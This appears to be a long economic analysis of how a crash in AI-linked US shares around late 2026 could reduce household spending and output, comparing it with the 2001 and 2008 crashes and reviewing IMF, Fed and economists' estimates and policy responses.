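But spending can rise and still be lower than it would have been without the crash. Households owned roughly $12 trillion of shares at the peak. If they lost half of that and cut spending by 2.5 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $150 billion less a year, a drop of about 2 percent. House prices, however, were rising by around 10 percent a year, which over two years would add about $2.5 trillion to the value of homes worth some $12 trillion. If households spent 5 cents of each dollar gained,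 as Beach and colleagues estimated for housing, that would raise spending by $125 billion.

| Change by 2002 | Rough yearly effect on demand |
|---|---|
| Business investment | −$200 billion |
| Spending, because of lost share wealth | −$150 billion |
| Spending, because of gains on homes | +$125 billion |

By these rough estimates, lost share wealth held back demand about three-quarters as much as the fall in investment did, and housing offset most of that effect. Total household wealth is consistent with this. Although the S&P 500 fell by half, American households were about $2.7 trillion richer in dollar terms at the end of 2002 than at the start of 2000, including what they had saved. The housing estimate is the weakest, since people may have spent more because borrowing was easy rather than because they felt richer. Mortgage debt and consumer credit were each growing by close to 10 percent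 a year.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in investment was due to share prices. Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and most of it was carrying no traffic when the boom ended. WorldCom, one of the largest, went bankrupt in July 2002 owing about $41 billion. Companies with such heavy debts and so much unused cable would have stopped ordering equipment even if their shares had held their value. Many businesses had also replaced their computers before 2000 because they feared date errors, so they needed fewer new ones afterwards. The link to share prices is clearer for the Silicon Valley start-ups that closed when they could no longer sell shares.

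The attacks of 11 September 2001 came in the sixth month of the recession. They closed the stock exchange until the following Monday and sharply reduced air travel and hotel stays. Economists look for the effects of lost share wealth in hotels and restaurants, so they can't use the national job figures for that autumn to separate those effects from the effects of the attacks. Carmakers then offered interest-free loans to bring back customers, and car sales jumped, which made consumer spending look healthier than it was.

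The government's response also softened the crash's effect on the economy. The Fed cut its rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001, and Congress sent out tax rebates. Disposable income rose about 3.5 percent after inflation in the year and a half after the recession began, even though wages fell. The rate cuts, which were partly a response to the share crash, also helped raise house prices by making mortgages cheaper. Some economists believe cheap credit in those years also fed the later housing bubble. If so, some of the economic damage from the dot-com crash came after 2007.

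In 2001, the telecoms bust and the September 11 attacks weakened the economy more than the fall in shares alone would have done, while housing, tax cuts and lower interest rates strengthened it. The mildness of that year's recession therefore does not prove that a share crash does little harm.

By 2007, unlike in 2001, house prices were falling along with share prices. Household debt had reached 20 percent of household assets by 2009, compared with a long-run average of about 13 percent, according to A Wealth of Common Sense's *How Rich Are American Households?* (2023). The proportion of mortgages in arrears rose by about two percentage points in little more than a year, after rising by a quarter of a point at most in 2001. Middle-income families also owned more shares than before, so they lost money on both shares and housing. Total household debt stopped growing, and people saved about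 3 percent more of their income than before the recession. Housing and debt probably explain most of the difference between the two recessions, rather than the slightly larger fall in share prices.

### Do crashes cause recessions or predict them?

Investors sell shares when they expect profits to fall, so the fact that a crash came before a recession is weak evidence that it caused the recession. In bear markets (falls of at least 20 percent) that come with recessions, share prices typically reach their low nine months before company profits do, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts.

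Yardeni and colleagues list every fall of 10 percent or more in the S&P 500. Setting their dates beside the official dates of US recessions gives this count for 1946 to 2022:

| Size of the fall | Number | Overlapped with a recession |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 percent | 30 | 5 |
| 20 to 35 percent | 9 | 4 |
| More than 35 percent | 4 | 4 |

On 4 December 2026, the autumn fall in share prices was still within the range in the top row of the table. Most falls of that size had little effect on the wider economy, but every deeper fall also passed through that range first.

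The bottom row doesn't show that a fall of more than 35 percent causes a recession. The falls that began in 1968 and 1973 came with high inflation and rising interest rates, and the second also with a jump in oil prices. In 2008 shares fell because banks were failing. Share prices had been roughly flat in the year before the recession began in December 2007, and most of the fall came while the economy was already shrinking. The Mercatus Center concludes that the crash of 2008 predicted the recession and did not cause it. That is probably right about how the recession started, but people whose retirement accounts lost a third of their value during it had another reason to spend less.

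The four falls in the bottom row are too few to separate these explanations statistically, and so are the four crashes compared above. The international data have more cases but the same problem. Jordà and colleagues say that a collapse in share prices may reflect a recession with other causes. Their sample also includes only recessions, so it can't show how often a crash passes without one. The comparison of US counties by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues is better evidence that falling share prices cause job losses. Past crashes do suggest that the surrounding conditions matter more than the size of the fall.

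How long prices stay low also matters, because the wealth effect builds over years. Morningstar's *What We've Learned From 150 Years of Stock Market Crashes* ranks crashes by both depth and recovery time. By that standard, the 1987 and 2000–02 crashes differed more than their percentage falls suggest, because the index took less than two years to set a new record after 1987 and more than seven after 2000.

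### How 2026 differs from 2000

US shares are now worth much more relative to the economy than they were in 2001. The International Monetary Fund put the value of the US stock market at 132 percent of output in 2001 and 226 percent in early 2026. On those figures, the same percentage fall in share prices would now destroy 1.7 times as much wealth relative to output. But the 2001 figure understates the dot-com peak, because the S&P 500 had already fallen about 14 percent from its record by the start of that year. The ratio at the peak was probably nearer 150 percent, which makes the multiple about 1.5.

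Household wealth was 616 percent of yearly disposable income at the end of 1999 and 781 percent in early 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) described the ratio as below its 2022 record but well above its historical average.

The IMF estimates, however, that American shares are overvalued by only about half as much as in the dot-com boom, because profits have grown along with prices. If shares therefore fell by half as much, or about 25 percent instead of 49, the loss would be about 56 percent of output, since shares are now worth 226 percent of output. The dot-com crash, which began from a peak ratio of 150 percent, wiped out about 74 percent. A much smaller fall could therefore do about three-quarters as much damage to wealth. The fall could also be larger than 25 percent, because a crash doesn't have to stop when shares reach a fair price, and today's profits depend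 partly on AI spending that would shrink in a crash.

| Difference from 2000 | Effect on the US economy |
|---|---|
| Shares worth more relative to output | Larger |
| Less help available from the federal budget | Larger |
| Shares less overvalued | Smaller |
| More shares in retirement accounts | Smaller per dollar lost |
| More US shares in foreign hands | Smaller at home, larger abroad |
| More AI debt outside banks | Uncertain |

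A crash in AI shares would cause losses for more people than the 2000 crash did, but retirement savers seem to cut their spending less per dollar lost than other investors do. Foreign investors would also bear a larger part of the loss, which would spread the damage to countries with few technology companies of their own.

Investment in information technology is at its highest share of US output since 2001, so a similar collapse is possible. It has grown more gradually than in the late 1990s, though growth sped up in 2025.

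Debt is the hardest difference to judge. American households are in better shape than in 2007. In 2023 their debts were about 12 percent of their assets, and their debt relative to income was back to its 2000 level. The worst damage after 2007 came from millions of families owing more than their homes were worth, and a fall in AI shares would not by itself cause that.

The IMF points out that AI companies increasingly borrow to invest and that many important ones are not listed, so their debts could have effects that did not occur in 2000. They may also have to replace their chips sooner than planned and borrow more to do it. The IMF had written earlier, in *A New Global Economic Landscape Slowly Takes Shape* (2025), that an AI bust "could rival the dot-com crash of 2000–01 in severity", citing the weight of a few companies in the indices and the role of private credit funds, which regulators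 watch less closely than banks. It also expected a slow recovery if too much money had gone into a few companies.

In the telecoms bust, bondholders lost a great deal on WorldCom and similar companies, but no large American bank failed as a result, and the recession stayed mild. AI debt would probably have to be much larger, or banks much more exposed to it, to cause a crisis like that of 2008.

The government has less room to help than in 2001. The federal budget was in surplus in 2000, which made tax rebates easy to agree on, but it now has a large deficit. The common claim that inflation would prevent the Fed from cutting interest rates in a crash is less certain. The Fed started cutting in January 2001, when inflation was about 3.7 percent, the same as in late 2026, and the yield on ten-year government bonds was also a little above 5 percent. It expected a weaker economy to bring inflation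 down.

Even if the Fed raises its rate in December 2026, it could quickly switch to cutting it in a crash, as it did in 1987. House prices helped the economy in 2001, but they are less likely to do so in a new crash. In 2001, they were already rising by 10 percent a year before the Fed's first rate cut.

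## Estimates of what a larger AI-led fall would do now

At its low point in November 2026, the S&P 500 was 11.6 percent below its record. Several economists have estimated that a much deeper fall would reduce Americans' spending by $200 billion to more than $700 billion a year, depending mainly on how far share prices fall and how strongly households react.

### Falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent

Mitra and Rapach of the Atlanta Fed worry that investors could suddenly turn pessimistic about AI. The ratio of share prices to companies' average profits over the past ten years is close to its dot-com peak, and companies are spending huge sums on a technology with uncertain returns. The two economists therefore projected how consumer spending would change if the S&P 500 fell by 25, 35 or 50 percent.

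In a calculation like theirs, the effect as a percentage of total spending is

fall in spending = m × (W × s ÷ C) × fall in share prices

where m is the response per dollar, W is household wealth, s is the part of it in shares and C is yearly consumer spending.

American households held $74 trillion of shares in mid-2026 (W × s), and consumer spending was running at about $22.5 trillion a year in the third quarter, according to Econbrowser. The shares were worth 3.3 years of spending. If households cut spending by 2.5 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a 10 percent fall in share prices lowers spending by 0.8 percent. In 2015, shares were worth about 1.7 years of spending, so the same fall would have lowered it by 0.4 percent. This growth in shareholdings probably helps explain why Mitra and Rapach find that spending responds more to the stock market than it used to.

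The table is a rough calculation that applies the three falls to mid-2026 holdings. Mitra and Rapach's own projection instead uses the response they estimated. They also conclude that the drop in spending would be large by historical standards.

| Fall from the record | S&P 500 | Wealth lost | Fall in spending at 2 cents | At 3 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 5,864 | $18.5 trillion | 1.6 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.1 percent |
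| 35 percent | 5,082 | $25.9 trillion | 2.3 percent | 3.5 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 3,909 | $37 trillion | 3.3 percent | 4.9 percent | 8.2 percent |

Studies of household spending best support a cut of 2 to 3 cents a year for each dollar of lost wealth. At that rate, a 35 percent fall in share prices would reduce spending by $520 billion to $780 billion a year. Consumer spending grew by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), so this cut would cancel about a year of growth or slightly more. If households made the whole cut within a year, total spending would stagnate or shrink. If they spread it over three years, spending would probably keep growing, but more slowly.

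A drop in AI-linked shares alone could hardly cause falls this large. The eight largest AI-linked companies make up 29 percent of the S&P 500. If no other share moved, these eight would have to lose 86 percent of their value to bring the index down by 25 percent. Even if they became worthless, the index would not fall by half. A 35 percent fall could happen if the eight lost 60 percent and all other shares lost 25 percent on average. For other shares to fall that much, investors would have to expect trouble well beyond AI, such as a recession or a shortage of credit.

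### One smaller and one larger estimate

Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, expects a smaller loss. He assumes that share prices fall from 40 to 30 times yearly profits, slightly above their average from 1989 to 2019. That is a drop of a quarter if profits stay the same. He estimates that households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose $10 trillion. If they cut yearly spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $200 billion a year less. He calculates that this loss of wealth, relative to the size of the economy, would be about half that of the housing and stock market crashes of 2006 to 2009.

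Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-highest official, gave a much larger estimate in an October 2025 essay for The Economist. She wrote that a crash on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. It would also lower US consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by 2 points, before counting any fall in investment. Her figures imply that households would cut spending by about 3.5 cents for each dollar they lost.

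Menzie Chinn reworked this estimate in Econbrowser's *What If?* and got a smaller loss. American households had about $51 trillion in shares and mutual funds in mid-2025, so a 26 percent fall would cost them $13.3 trillion. Spending would drop over several years by 1.9 percent if households cut it by 3 cents for each dollar lost, or by 3 percent if they cut it by 5 cents. Chinn suspects that Gopinath's total includes shares owned by foreigners, but Gopinath gave foreigners' losses separately. She more likely assumed a deeper fall. Chinn's 26 percent covers only the year to the end of 2001, while the S&P 500 lost 49 percent over the whole dot-com crash.

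### The IMF's scenarios

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2025) uses a model of the world economy instead of a single spending response. In one scenario, tariffs rise, people expect higher inflation, governments pay more to borrow and foreigners want fewer American assets, all at the same time. For two years, companies also pay more to borrow, by half a percentage point in rich countries and China and by a full point in most emerging markets. As part of this tightening, US share prices fall modestly, partly because AI shares lose value.

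All these shocks together reduce world output by 1.2 percent in 2026. Higher borrowing costs for governments and companies, together with the fall in share prices, account for half of that, or 0.6 points, and lower world investment by 3 percent. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that the AI correction and tighter credit would reduce world output by 0.4 percent. The other 0.2 points presumably come from governments' higher borrowing costs.

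That figure is small because the scenario is mild. The IMF added that the loss would be larger if technology investment fell sharply, if AI raised productivity less than expected or if shares fell further.

A year later the IMF examined a much worse outcome, in which the AI boom turns into a crash. World growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in The Wall Street Journal. In this scenario AI disappoints, or AI companies earn far less than investors expect. American investment falls, Asian countries export less, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast and did not say how likely it was. It also modelled two better outcomes, one with rapid productivity growth and one in which chip makers cannot keep up with demand.

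The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.4 percent in 2027. If growth in 2028 would otherwise be similar, the crash would reduce it to about 2 percent. Growth has rarely been lower than that since 1980. Asia has more to lose than in 2000. South Korea's exports were more than 80 percent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, largely because of AI.

### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the estimates on one scale. Bivens and Chinn estimate only the effect on spending, so their output figures use Gopinath's ratio of 2 points of output for 3.5 points of spending. Output falls by less than spending because consumer spending is only about two-thirds of GDP, and some of it goes on imports.

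| Estimate | Fall in US shares | Loss to US households | Fall in yearly US spending | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bivens | 25 percent | $10 trillion | 1 percent | 0.6 percent (US) |
| Econbrowser | 26 percent | $13.3 trillion | 1.9 to 3 percent | 1.1 to 1.7 percent (US) |
| Gopinath | As in the dot-com crash | Over $20 trillion | 3.5 percent | 2 percent (US) |
| IMF, 2025 | Modest | Not given | Not given | 0.4 percent (world) |
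| IMF, 2026 | Severe | Not given | Not given | Up to 1.3 points off growth in 2028 (world) |

Gopinath estimates a drop in spending about three and a half times as large as Bivens does. She assumes that households lose twice as much wealth and cut spending by 3.5 cents per dollar lost, instead of 2 cents. The two assumptions contribute about equally to the gap.

The estimate depends almost as much on which shares it counts. Bivens's $40 trillion is close to the value of the shares that households own directly, so it probably leaves out most retirement accounts. If the full mid-2026 total of $74 trillion fell by his 25 percent, and people cut spending by his 2 cents per dollar lost, spending would fall by $370 billion instead of $200 billion. Some of that difference comes from the rise in share prices since he wrote. His low figure of 2 cents fits the broader count better, because people seem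 to spend less out of retirement accounts than out of other shares.

The IMF's 0.4 percent is not directly comparable with the household figures. In its 2025 model, central banks change interest rates in response to the shocks, and tax payments and benefits adjust automatically. The three household calculations exclude these responses, which would reduce the damage, and also leave out investment, credit and taxes.

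Chinn notes that much of the equipment is imported, so a cut in investment may add less to the American loss than its size suggests. If the four largest AI spenders cut their budgets by 30 percent, the rough assumptions used earlier for data-centre jobs imply that American workers and suppliers would lose about $55 billion of business a year, or about 0.2 percent of GDP.

Credit problems could make the damage much larger, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. In late 2025 The Economist thought a stock market crash was unlikely to set off a broad financial crisis because borrowing played a much smaller part than in the housing boom, but companies have borrowed heavily since then. The large cloud companies' share of new bonds from financially strong borrowers has grown from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years, according to *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva,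 2026). Most of these companies now spend more cash than they bring in, according to a European Central Bank review cited in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026).

Georgieva, who heads the IMF, also points to circular deals, in which cloud companies invest in AI laboratories that then rent computing power from them. If a laboratory fails, the cloud company that invested in it loses both an investment and a customer. The IMF's October 2026 report on financial stability also warned that losses could spread through such links between companies, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026).

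Foreign investors' losses could also hurt the American economy. If these investors lost $15 trillion and cut their annual spending by 2 to 3 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $300 billion to $450 billion less a year, and part of that cut would fall on American goods. A weaker dollar would increase their losses in their own currencies, though it would also make American exports cheaper.

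The British crash scenario includes lower tax revenue, which reduces output only if governments respond by cutting spending or raising taxes. Most American states would have to do one or the other.

### What the Federal Reserve usually does

The Federal Reserve has often cut interest rates after share prices fell. Investors call this the "Fed put", after a contract that lets its owner sell shares at a guaranteed minimum price. *The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2021) compared changes in share prices between the Fed's policy meetings with the Fed's later decisions. Since the mid-1990s, the Fed has typically cut its interest rate by a total of more than one percentage point in the year after a 10 percent fall between two meetings. Rises in share prices had a much weaker effect.

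Bad economic news could cause both a fall in share prices and a rate cut, so Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen also examined the minutes and transcripts of Fed meetings to see whether the Fed was reacting to share prices. Rate cuts tended to follow when officials mentioned falling share prices more often. Officials mostly discussed the stock market as an influence on consumer spending, and less often as a sign of where the economy was heading. Fed staff also lowered their growth forecasts after share prices fell.

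The wealth effect is larger in dollars now, so the Fed may have more reason to act. McGeever argues in *Wall Street slump could secure Fed rate cut* that the Fed might no longer wait for markets to stop working properly before acting, because the economy depends so much on shareholders' wealth.

By a rough calculation, the Fed would have to cut interest rates by more than 3 percentage points to offset a 35 percent fall in shares. If spending drops by 2.5 cents for each dollar of share wealth lost, such a fall would reduce spending by about $650 billion a year and output by about 1.6 percent. The calculation assumes that a one-point rate cut raises output by half a percent after two years, which is within the range of common forecasting models. The Fed cut rates by 4.75 points in 2001. The pattern Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found would also imply a cut of at least 3.5 points, if it holds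 for falls this large.

However, rate cuts take time to work, and they help different people from those who lost money in the fall. A lower mortgage rate may lead a young couple to buy a house, but it does little for a retiree with no debts whose account has shrunk by a third.

### Inflation, oil and bond yields in late 2026

Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen's evidence comes from years when American inflation was mostly low. In 2022, when inflation was high, the Fed raised its rate even though shares were falling. Inflation in late 2026 is lower than in 2022 but still well above the Fed's 2 percent target. It was 4.2 percent in May, according to EconoFact's *The Economy and the Tenuously Resilient Consumer* (2026), and 3.7 percent by November. The IMF does not expect US core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to return to 2 percent until mid-2028, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up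 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

The war with Iran accounts for part of this inflation. Lawder (2026) reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that oil cost more than $100 a barrel in October. The IMF assumes in its forecasts that tankers can use the Strait of Hormuz again from March 2027. If the strait stays closed and stocks of oil run low, prices could jump at the same time as shares fall. The Fed would then have to choose between limiting inflation and protecting jobs.

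A crash would slow inflation, because people who spend less also buy less petrol. *Santa's Stock Portfolio Just Took a Hit* (Chan, 2026) reports that petrol became cheaper in November while share prices were falling. One month is weak evidence, since news about the war also moves oil prices. But the Fed would probably cut rates in a deep crash even with inflation above 3 percent, as it did in 2001. The IMF recommended in January that central banks cut quickly if AI shares fell sharply and demand dropped. Inflation seems more likely to delay or shrink the first cuts than to prevent them.

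Bond yields could be a greater obstacle. The Fed sets the interest rate on overnight loans, but rates on mortgages and company bonds depend more on the yield of ten-year government bonds, which was near 5 percent in late November. That yield usually falls when investors expect the Fed to cut, but it might stay high if they were worried about government debt or inflation. The IMF's 2025 scenario includes a one-percentage-point rise in the extra yield investors demand on long-term bonds. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts trouble in commodity and bond markets in a separate scenario, but it could happen at the same time as a crash in AI shares.

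The Fed can push long-term yields down by buying bonds, as it did after 2008. Kevin Warsh, who became its chair in 2026, has criticised large bond purchases for years. He might still use them in an emergency, but investors cannot count on it.

Congress could also send people money. If households spent half of what they received, replacing $650 billion of lost spending would take payments of $1.3 trillion. Borrowing that much at 5 percent would add $65 billion a year to the government's interest bill. Unemployment benefits, food aid and public health insurance grow without a new vote when people lose income, so economists call them automatic stabilisers. *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, by Josh Bivens, points out that the tax and spending law of 2025 weakened two of them, the Medicaid health programme and food stamps. Bivens also wants the Fed to keep its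 power to rescue markets in a financial crisis.

### Do retirement savings protect technology companies from regulation?

Some people expect governments to avoid policies that would lower share prices, because so many voters own shares. If strict rules on AI reduced the value of Nvidia and Microsoft, millions of retirement accounts would shrink, and their owners might blame the government. Fortune (2025) similarly argued that central bankers and members of Congress have more reason to support the market because the economy relies on well-off people whose spending depends on share prices.

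President Trump's call for Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive fits this argument, since it came after a week when savers lost a good deal of money. But he may also have wanted to protect a company that matters in the competition with China, and one case is not enough to separate these motives.

Rules on a few companies would cost most savers little. If a new law permanently lowered the value of the eight largest AI-linked companies by 10 percent, a 30-year-old in a target-date fund would lose 1.4 percent of the account and a 64-year-old would lose 0.8 percent. The median account of people aged 55 to 64 would lose about $750. Few savers would notice the loss among the market's ordinary movements or know which law had caused it.

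An index fund may also own the companies that benefit from a rule. If a competition authority made it easier for customers to leave Microsoft's cloud service, Amazon might win some of them, and an S&P 500 fund owns shares in both companies. Restraint does not always lower share prices. Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced a delay in training its next model.

Voters and governments have often acted against the interests of technology shareholders. More than half of American families own shares, yet candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction won races in November 2026. The US government sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023 for abusing their market power, when both companies were already among index funds' largest holdings.

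Comparing countries gives a rough test of the theory that pension exposure to American shares discourages regulation of large technology companies. French workers' pensions depend very little on American shares, and France is subject to strict European Union rules on large technology platforms. That fits the theory, but the EU also has few technology giants of its own to protect. Britain is a better test because a young worker's default pension fund there has about as much in the largest AI-linked companies as an American one. Britain's competition authority still placed Google and Apple under special supervision in October 2025, so this exposure has not prevented regulation, though it may have made it milder.

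Dean Baker argues in *Bursting The AI Bubble Just Might Be Better For (Almost) Everyone* that most people need not want share prices to stay high. He says that if rich shareholders spent less, the economy would have more room for public programmes that help everyone else, and that the obstacles to such programmes are political. Ownership figures partly support him, since the richest tenth of households own more than four-fifths of all shares. But his argument depends on the government replacing the lost spending quickly. If it does not, waiters and builders who own few shares could lose their jobs, as many did after 2008.

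Other motives for protecting AI companies are probably stronger than concern for retirement accounts. California relies on tax from technology workers' pay and capital gains, and towns with data centres want the construction jobs. The companies can also pay lobbyists and threaten to build elsewhere.
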